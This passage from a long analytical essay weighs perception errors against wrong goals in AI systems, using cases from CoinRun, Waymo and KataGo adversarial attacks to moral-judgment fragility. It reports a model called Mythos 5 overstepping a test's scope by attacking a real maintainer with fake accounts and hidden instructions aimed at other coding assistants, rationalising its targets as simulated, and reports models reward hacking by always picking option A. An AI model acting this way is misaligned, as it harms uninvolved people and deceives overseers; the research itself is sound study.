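The calculation distinguishes purposeful behaviour from aimless behaviour, but a perception error can also produce behaviour that looks purposeful. After its collision, the Cruise car steered for the edge of the road. An observer who saw only its movements could classify it as an agent with a bad goal, although it was acting on a false belief about where the impact had occurred. Perception may have been involved even in CoinRun, since Langosco and colleagues write in their introduction that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" once it is somewhere else.

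Langosco and colleagues explain that they studied games instead of classifiers because skill and goals are easier to tell apart in games. Skill in a game roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to the reward function, so an agent can visibly have one without the other. A classifier only produces a label. If it labels a dog "cat", nothing else in its behaviour shows whether it tried to find cats and failed or succeeded at finding something else. Langosco and colleagues cite the dispute started by Ilyas and colleagues, over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features, as an example of this difficulty.

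### One policy and several explanations

The difficulty extends beyond classifiers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour is not enough to determine its goal. They were studying machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any system that acts.

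"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits a system into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the system's rationality, biases, limits and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. This is easy to prove, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

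For example, a car might brake for people only when they are upright. Let *R* be a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the car does and 0 to the alternative.

| On the road | What the car does | *R* for braking | *R* for driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing person | Brakes | 1 | 0 |
| Person lying down | Drives on | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | Drives on | 0 | 1 |

A rational car with reward *R* picks the larger number in each row, which produces this behaviour. An anti-rational car, which always picks the action with the lowest reward, behaves identically if it has the opposite reward function, with every sign reversed so that the 1s become −1s. A car with no reward function that follows the second column as a list of instructions also behaves identically.

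These explanations are artificial, but the same table also fits the two that investigators would care about. In one, the car sees everything correctly but gives no weight to people lying down. In the other, braking for any person would earn it a reward of 1, but it mistakes someone lying down for empty road and acts sensibly on that belief. The wrong goal and the perception error are two ways of splitting the same policy into a planner and a reward.

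Watching the car on more roads would not help, because the table already covers every situation in the example. So the problem is worse than in CoinRun, where researchers could distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" by moving the coin.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Once a program contains the policy, it needs only a few more lines to produce the anti-rational explanation or the one with no reward, so these explanations are among the simplest available. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also makes the program barely longer, so we can't even use simplicity to tell whether a system has a particular goal or the opposite one.

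The explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify which mistakes the system makes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally from human biases, and it may not hold for a machine with a simple design. Their results also assume a computer language in which basic operations are short.

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. They call these beliefs normative assumptions.

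### Correcting the belief

In practice, investigators have much more evidence than behaviour alone. They may have the training data, the reward function and the software. They can read the goal of a robot that plans by searching in its code. They can also retrain a system slightly, change its instructions and run it again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person.

Investigators can test for a perception error by rerunning a case in which the system acted badly, correcting only what it got wrong about the situation. If a self-driving car now brakes when its planning software receives the message "person on the road", the original failure was one of perception. If it still drives on, something after perception is at fault.

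The test assumes, as people normally do, that a system acts fairly sensibly on its beliefs and that correcting a belief leaves its goal unchanged. If both assumptions hold, a perception error and a wrong goal lead to different behaviour after the correction. The test doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because someone who rejects these assumptions could still explain the car's braking as the behaviour of an anti-rational machine with an inverted reward.

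In an experiment close to this test, Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent kept following the wrong partner despite observing its negative reward. But the agent had learned with a partner that was always right, so it may have observed the reward without understanding what it implied, and other systems that ignore a correction may also have failed to understand it.

### A classifier that read the wrong part of the picture

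*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that seemed able to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In the training data, the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. So the networks learned to rely partly on signs of the source, such as text markers near the edge of the image, and did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

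*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists this study among its examples of goal misgeneralization. The label has some appeal because the networks were good at telling the sources apart, which coincided with the intended task during training.

However, it is hard to say what correcting the perception would mean here. The marker was in the picture, so the network made no error in detecting it. Investigators could erase the marker and see whether the diagnosis changed, which would show what the network relied on but not whether that reliance was a goal. They couldn't supply the fact that the patient was infected and see what the network did next, because a classifier only outputs a diagnosis and has no separate stage at which it acts on what it has perceived.

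Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the networks had a wrong goal if developers could quickly tune them to diagnose the disease from the lungs, because they then had the required capability and used it for something else. If the lungs in these pictures contain too little information, or the networks could not extract it, it was a capability failure.

Hadshar recognises this difficulty and gives a similar example, a network that learned to call tumours malignant when there was a ruler in the photograph. Such a network competently predicts the wrong thing and therefore fails at the right one. Hadshar suggests that developers are unlikely to deploy systems whose wrong goals also make them incompetent. This is reassuring only if developers' tests reveal the incompetence. The X-ray networks did well on new pictures from the sources they had trained on, so a developer who tested them only on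 such pictures would have had no warning.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

A driverless car acts on what it perceives, so the test should work better. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped while children get on or off. In September 2025, a Waymo driverless taxi drove around such a bus in Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board also began an investigation in January 2026.

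The Atlanta car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving and that the car could not see the lights or the stop arm from there. If so, the car lacked information that an ordinary driver in the same position might also have lacked.

But a car that perceived the scene correctly could also have stopped and then driven on. It might have treated the bus like a stop sign, where a driver may leave once the way is clear, or given too much weight to getting its passenger to the destination. A remote worker could also have given the car false information, since Waymo's cars can ask remote workers for help with a confusing scene.

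Waymo's engineers could separate most of these possibilities by replaying the recorded scene with the software correctly told that a school bus was there with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. If the planning software then kept the car still, detection had failed. If the car drove on, the decision was at fault, but that would still not establish a wrong goal. The software might treat a school bus like a stop sign, which is an error about the law that engineers might fix by adding a rule. The car would have something like a wrong goal only if its software already had the correct rule and gave it too little weight against a delay.

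The school district reported further violations after Waymo had updated the software. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the update could have failed either by changing the wrong component or by fixing the right one badly. An update's success or failure would be strong evidence only if the update changed just what the car perceived or just how it responded to what it perceived.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

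The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a much more detailed test of correcting a belief on a language model. In July 2026, it was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a challenge that required breaking into a simulated network and retrieving a piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

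In the worst run, the AI tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the challenge. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and it tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack failed, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, it mistook real people for part of a simulation and acted as it would have been allowed to act in one, which resembles a perception failure. AISI's first report, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in August, left open how far the model had recognised that its targets were real.

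Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

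After about four corrections on average, Mythos 5 began replying more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 corrections, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed.

They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs, which AISI found concerning. An explicit prohibition usually stopped the model, but the facts that made the prohibition necessary did not. That fits a system that aims to finish its task and respects the limits it notices, but on its own gives little weight to the people its actions affect.

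These results are hard to reconcile with a simple perception error, but they don't show that Mythos 5 clearly believed its target was real when it attacked. While it worked, it often stated that the maintainer was simulated, though it often answered differently when the researchers questioned it separately. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

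Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used more than any other model they tested, including less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain the difference. Every invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas simple confusion should have produced some errors in each direction. The researchers call this pattern a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by the aim of completing the task. Anthropic noticed something similar in other incidents, in which its Claude models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet.

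This undermines one of the test's assumptions. If the goal influences what the system believes, investigators can't correct the belief and leave everything else unchanged, because the system may reason its way back to the error. In that case the false belief was partly a product of the goal, and the incident can't be neatly classified as either a mistake or misalignment. Training that changed how the model weighed harm against finishing the task might have helped, but better evidence about the maintainer would not have helped much.

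A model's reasons for not attacking are also informative. In a second evaluation, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, another Anthropic model. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly wrote in its reasoning that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, which shows less restraint than deciding not to attack.

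These results call for caution because the reruns took place in a simulation. A model that suspected this would have been right, and its attack would have been less alarming. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the reruns because it suspected this too often. They think the problem did not seriously affect their findings on Mythos 5, which described internet services in the invented scenarios as real more often than as simulated. The gap between what models said and what they did also depended on the question. Six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they said, when questioned separately, that it would harm real people. The gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

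### What interpretability adds

Hadshar's 2023 review, which drew on interviews with six researchers on existential risk from AI, found that nobody could show conclusively which goal a system had learned, or whether it had learned one at all. Researchers could observe what a system did but not how it worked inside. The known examples therefore established only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralization. A system that seemed to pursue the wrong goal might only have been following a bad rule of thumb. Hadshar also considered that the distinction might not matter, since a capable system that acts as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, however it works inside.

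The distinction between a perception error and a wrong goal matters for predicting what a system will do next. If a car fails to brake for people lying down because it can't see them, a better detector should fix the problem, but it won't if the car gives their safety no weight. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has begun to supply evidence that helps tell the two apart.

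*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network from one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments. The network controlled a mouse that had learned in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner, and the mouse often went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers found eleven channels, which are groups of values inside the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing those values, they could partly steer the mouse towards other squares. So a failure to register the cheese was probably not why the mouse passed it by. They also found that the network had several goals and that which one it pursued depended on the maze, so a single goal of reaching the corner would not have been a good description either.

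Finding a goal in a language model is harder, but Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) reported some success in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to conceal this, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and the planted goal could be stated in a sentence, whereas goals that arise by accident may be less simple.

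The same methods could improve the test of correcting a belief. If researchers could identify the internal activity that distinguishes a real person from a simulated one, they could check what Mythos 5 represented when it wrote the malicious code, and they could change that representation directly instead of adding sentences to a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify these.

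## Whether failures inside the tested domain fade as models improve

If perception failures disappear as models become more competent, they are poor evidence about advanced AI. Models make far fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs than they did ten years ago, but a model can improve on these inputs while its worst errors remain.

Researchers therefore measure two error rates. The average-case error is the chance that a model *f* gives the wrong label to an ordinary input *x* whose correct label is *y*. The worst-case error is the chance that at least one permitted alteration *δ* makes *f(x + δ)* differ from *y*. Benchmarks usually report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the worst-case error. Suppose a network labels 10,000 test pictures correctly, but an attacker can find a permitted alteration that changes the label for 3,000 of them. The network's ordinary accuracy is 100% and its robust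 accuracy is 70%.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole" with 99% confidence after a change nobody can see. Carlini admits that this error is no threat, but values attackers as a way to estimate the worst case. If someone who is trying to make a model fail can't do it, the model won't fail by chance either. But a successful attack doesn't show that the model would fail by chance, since the attack may need an input that would practically never occur otherwise.

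A failed attack is also reassuring only if the attack was any good. Carlini describes a defence from a leading security conference that had been tested with an attack that made the classifier more accurate. Carlini changed one character of the code, which reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Go is a good domain for studying errors that persist in highly capable systems. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player can capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The program looks ahead at possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. It learned mainly by playing against itself, and the rules determine exactly who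 won, so no faulty reward model was involved. When KataGo misjudges a position it can see in full, the error is in its perception rather than its goal.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and then moved on to stronger ones.

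The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games against that version.

A new attacker, trained by the same procedure against the repaired KataGo, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it still lost 95.7% of 1,052 games. Even at ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the original KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training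 the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misreads the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

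So competence did not remove the error, at least in this case. More search reduced it, and Wang and colleagues regard search as a useful but incomplete defence. They also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But there were reasons to expect KataGo to be unusually robust, since it was far stronger than any human player and had trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to beat it.

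### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In the first, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, because a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Convolutional networks build up their reading of a board from small patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that they might therefore learn a local rule for judging whether a group survives, which might fail on large groups.

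Each defence worked against the original attacker or nearly so, but all of them lost to newly trained ones:

| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings, December 2023 version | Making KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on rings, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
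| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made the program harder to beat. The attacker that used a long ring won easily against a shallow search but hardly ever against a deeper one, and further training didn't help that attacker. The other attackers did better, and the attacks on the nine-round version took between about 5% and 26% of the computing that had gone into that version. Human players see the various rings as nearly the same problem, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks never learned the general idea of a ring, even though they needed it to win many of their training games.

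KataGo's developer gave a likely reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about these results. Rings can differ in size, in what they enclose, in how well their stones connect and in many other ways, so there are enormously many combinations. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups quite well, but it rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to rings well enough. Any one attacker will find and exploit only one or two of the resulting gaps.

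The giveaway of two stones had a different cause. It depends on a rule against repeating an earlier position, which affects the right move in far fewer than one position in a thousand. The network receives the rule as an input, but the developer found that its predictions in these positions were the same under every version of the rule. The giveaway is harmless in most games where that shape appears, so the network had probably learned a rule of thumb that is nearly always correct.

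On this account, the Go failures resemble the Cruise crash more than the invisible noise added to the panda image. The Go failures and the crash both came from situations that were permitted but rare in the system's experience. But a Go opponent can steer the game towards the rare situation every time.

A better defence may exist. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a faster way to find attacks would let developers train against many more. Tseng and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, training against a varied population of opponents or updating the program while attackers are still experimenting on it.

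KataGo has improved since then, with a very strong new network added in April 2026, so the win rates from 2024 describe older versions. In July 2026, the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat it in a match, losing the first game and winning the next two. Seoul Shinmun's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) notes that Shin began with a two-stone advantage, and Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes the deciding win to a strategy of avoiding fights and building territory. His victory is weak evidence that the blind spot remains, because he is a very strong player who won at ordinary Go with a head start, not a much weaker player who gave away nine stones and won with a trick.

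Better evidence comes from games small enough for a computer to work out the perfect move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested programs of KataGo's general type on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a grid. The programs played very well but persistently failed to follow the exact sequences of moves that perfect play requires. Training them with more information from the perfect solution narrowed the gap substantially, but most real tasks have no such solution to learn from.

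### Robust accuracy in vision

Researchers have measured worst-case error in image classifiers for longer than in other systems. According to Carlini, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had been rising steadily by 2020 and would have reached about 90% by 2024 if it had kept rising at the same rate, but progress almost stopped.

The figures for ImageNet were lower. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reported in 2023 that the best ordinary classifier labelled 91% of unaltered pictures correctly. A leading defence called DiffPure managed 74% on unaltered pictures and 43% under a mild attack. FAR.AI called the loss on unaltered pictures a "robustness tax". Another leading defence, DensePure, lost less accuracy, but its 84% on unaltered pictures in 2022 only equalled what undefended classifiers had achieved four years earlier. A company whose customers rarely meet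 attackers has little reason to accept a less accurate classifier.

The most informative study of scale is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues. They measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic training images. They applied their findings to use computing power more efficiently and reached 74% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous best. The best ordinary accuracy on the same images was close to 100%.

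Their fitted curves predict that robust accuracy will keep growing slowly with scale and level off at around 90%, but they considered it impractical to get far beyond 74% by scaling alone. To interpret this limit, they showed people altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some permitted alterations change what a picture shows, so the original label is no longer right.

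A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore be a mistake. The relevant gap is the 16 points between the network and people, not the 26 points between the network and 100%. The curves give no sign that improvement will stop well below human performance. But the human test was small, and the result covers only one kind of attack. A real attacker can also rotate an object, put a sticker on it or search through natural photographs for one that the network gets wrong, and FAR.AI cites evidence that protecting a network against one type of alteration can weaken its protection against another.

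### Attacks that also change what people see

If robust training brings a network closer to human perception, the alterations that still fool it should start to fool people too. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an early sign of this in a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits. Small alterations had little effect on the network. Larger ones fooled it, but many of them made sense to a person, such as erasing part of a 9's loop so that it looked like a 7 or a 4. Some meaningless specks remained in the altered images, and other kinds of attack still worked.

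Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo tested the idea on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They measured the distance between two pictures as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. For the pictures they used, the largest possible distance is about 388, and two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. They trained classifiers to resist alterations of size 1, 3 or 10, then searched for alterations of size up to 30 that changed the classifiers' answers.

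People saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. The alterations often changed what they reported seeing too, even though random changes of the same size had no effect. An alteration less than a quarter the size of the difference between two typical photographs could make one animal look like another.

This is good evidence that robust training makes networks rely more on features that people also use. Many adversarial examples found for the robust networks also change people's judgments, whereas those found for an ordinary network do not. But the experiment does not show full convergence. It started from changes that fooled the network and tested whether they affected people, so it could not reveal distinctions that people make and the network misses. The viewing times were also short, and someone with a minute to study a picture may recognize the original animal.

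The result also makes human perception a less reassuring standard. Contrary to Fort's hope, people seem to have weak points too, which nobody had found because nobody can run a directed search on a human brain. If human judgment has such weak points, a network that copied it perfectly would have them too.

A more direct way to make networks see as people do is to train them on human judgments of similarity, as Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). Ordinary vision models capture fine distinctions well but often miss the broader categories that people use, such as that a lizard and a dog are both animals. The researchers trained a teacher model to imitate human judgments of which pictures are alike, then used it to adjust several large vision models. The adjusted models matched human judgments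 more closely, including about which comparisons were difficult. They also generalized better and performed better on pictures unlike their training data.

That is encouraging about long-tail failures, because a network with sensible broad categories may make a smaller mistake on an unusual input. A car that doesn't recognise a person in an odd posture is safer if it at least classifies the shape as a living thing. But performance on unfamiliar pictures is an average, and it can rise even while people searching for errors continue to find them.

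### How much a clean test record proves

As models improve, testers see fewer failures, and eventually they may see none. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So testers who see no failures in *n* tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

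Ten million tests without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at 3 in 10 million, which still allows 300 failures in a billion uses. The true rate could be far lower, but the tests can't show that. The standard that followed from Carlsmith's argument, at most one successful bid for power in 100 million decisions, would require about 300 million tests without a failure.

Cruise's cars drove five million miles before first injuring a pedestrian. If each mile counts as an independent test, that record rules out only rates above roughly one injury in 1.7 million miles. To rule out even the highest rate in Cruise's later estimate, one such collision in 10 million miles, the company would have needed 30 million miles without one. It would also have had to restart the count after any software change that might have affected the result.

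The tests must also be independent. A million recordings of the same junction on sunny afternoons are much closer to one test than to a million.

The bound also applies only while use matches the tests. The repaired KataGo lost none of its 1,000 games to the first attacker, which by the rule of three put its chance of losing such a game below 0.3%. That bound was correct for the first attacker, but KataGo then lost every game to the second. In the spheres experiment, even the inputs stayed within the tested range, and only the way of choosing them changed, from random sampling to a search.

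As models improve, their remaining failures become harder to find. A million tests of a system that fails once in 1,000 uses yield about 1,000 failures for engineers to study and repair, but the same tests will almost certainly yield none if the system fails once in 100 million uses. Searching for failures is far more efficient than waiting for them, but it requires a method that works. Carlini thinks it takes about two days to find out whether a defence for an image classifier is sound, and doubted in 2024 that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. Text gives an attacker fewer options than pixels do, so language models may be easier to defend, but researchers might not be able to tell whether a defence had worked.

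### The 2018 predictions about scale

Yudkowsky predicted that computing power alone would not remove hidden errors. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would remove them, given enough capacity and data. These claims are compatible because Christiano was relying on adversarial training as well as on scale.

The evidence on scale alone favours Yudkowsky. KataGo's 2022 network had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor, and it still made a mistake that a beginner can learn to avoid. Ordinary image classifiers became almost perfect on standard pictures without becoming robust. Greater capability does help somewhat. FAR.AI notes that pre-training, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of data, makes image classifiers more robust, and deeper search helped KataGo.

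Christiano's guess is harder to score because he gave no figure for "enough". Bartoldson and colleagues' results support its direction, since robust accuracy rose with size and data and seemed to be heading for roughly the human level. The perceptual experiments also suggest that neural networks need not make these errors. In Go, however, nine rounds of adversarial training left errors that a new attacker could find with a small fraction of the training compute. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that after much more of this training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute, which would prove Christiano right, but nobody has shown this.

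Yudkowsky's forecast also covered only competitive methods and had a deadline, the first attempts at artificial general intelligence, so a defence that arrives too late or reduces accuracy too much would not count against it. On those terms, the evidence as of 2024 favoured his forecast. The robust classifiers were less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best undefended ones, and according to the curves, reaching human-level robustness with the methods of the time would have taken an impractical amount of computing. A better method could change this quickly. One of Bartoldson and colleagues' smaller networks slightly beat the previous best with a fifth less computing for training.

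## Whether learned goals have been seen to fail inside tested conditions

Researchers have also looked directly for hidden errors in what language models judge to be right and what they pursue. Where these studies are good enough, they can replace the analogy with perception. But many of the failures they report occurred in models that the researchers had deliberately altered, or in situations that the models' training had not covered. These failures are weaker evidence about whether an ordinary system's goals will fail under familiar conditions.

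### Moral verdicts that change with the wording

If a model's judgment of who was at fault in a quarrel changes when the same events are described in different words, that is the closest parallel in values to a perception failure. The rewording doesn't change what happened, just as a little added noise doesn't change what animal is in a photo of a panda.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral views could not be upheld.

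*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) describes a larger test, which used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One language model rewrote the posts and four others judged them. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one kept the original conflict.

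Trivial edits, such as a change to the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is mostly noise, since the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of cases when they were shown the same text again. But retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%. The format of the question mattered even more. A model often gave a different verdict on the same post when the researchers asked for the explanation first, moved the instructions, or left them out.

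These failures arose naturally in ordinary released models, and they fall well within normal use, since people ask chatbots for this kind of advice. The mechanism is similar to that of a perception failure, in that an irrelevant feature changes the answer. The rates are averages, and a search for the wording most likely to flip each verdict would probably have flipped more of them.

Still, the flips are weaker evidence about values than they seem, because they were concentrated in ambiguous cases, where a small change can sway a reasonable judge. A change of narrator may also give the model relevant information, since people tend to leave things out when they tell their own story. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that human verdicts also shift with context, such as how emotionally vivid a case is and how the people in it are related. A model whose verdicts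 never shifted with context would therefore differ from people. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that added context changed models' choices in everyday dilemmas about 10% of the time when integrity was at stake and 18% of the time when compassion was.

A model's verdict on a stranger's dispute also shows how it classifies a situation, not what its goals are. A model with unstable verdicts might still behave consistently when it is the one acting.

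### Good behaviour in the wrong place

When a user asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was wrong and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Another user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room. The model treated the message as an amusing riddle and explained that the boy was a donkey.

These examples come from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or correcting false claims. Each dataset also contains accidental patterns. If the coding examples happen to use formal vocabulary, for instance, the model may learn to answer formal questions with code.

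To find such failures, the researchers built a search tool that writes several hundred prompts from short descriptions, such as "the query is in Russian". A judge model scores how inappropriate each reply is, and the tool writes new prompts that favour the descriptions behind the worst replies, repeating this for up to 20 rounds. In the final set of prompts, 52% drew an unwarranted contradiction from Haiku 4.5, compared with 9% from Opus 4.5. Because the search selects for failures, these rates do not show how often users meet the problem. But the failures did not depend on exact phrasing, since the models still failed on reworded prompts at rates that were typically in the tens of percent.

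To find the cause, the team studied Tülu 3, whose training data is public, and traced many of its failures to simple accidental patterns in that data. The same mechanism made the X-ray networks rely on text markers. Here it occurred naturally, in released products, on ordinary requests. The models applied the wrong behaviour, though, which doesn't show that they had the wrong goal. Haiku 4.5 had evidently computed the sum correctly, and nothing suggests that it was trying to contradict people.

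### A correct reward that taught the wrong rule

A simple experiment shows how a pattern like this can become something closer to a wrong goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. Language models were then trained on these questions by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct choices. Every reward was therefore accurate, but solving the problem and picking A brought the same reward, just as getting the coin and going right did in CoinRun.

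They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. A version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters picked A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled answers got 67% right. Many of the models could still do the mathematics. According to a judge model, the 3-billion-parameter version wrote reasoning that supported the right answer but then chose a wrong one, usually A, in 66% of cases. A cruder check, which only looked for the right number in the reasoning, gave 19%.

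The habit also affected a moral choice. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful option and honest work, it chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when that option was A, and never when it was B. The model had a shortcut like a faulty classifier's, but a tester who saw only the first version would have mistaken it for a preference for harm.

The researchers induced this failure, and the moral test had only one question. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 mostly resisted the shortcut, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not. Further training on shuffled answers helped unevenly, and two runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still picked A on about 84% of questions from other subjects.

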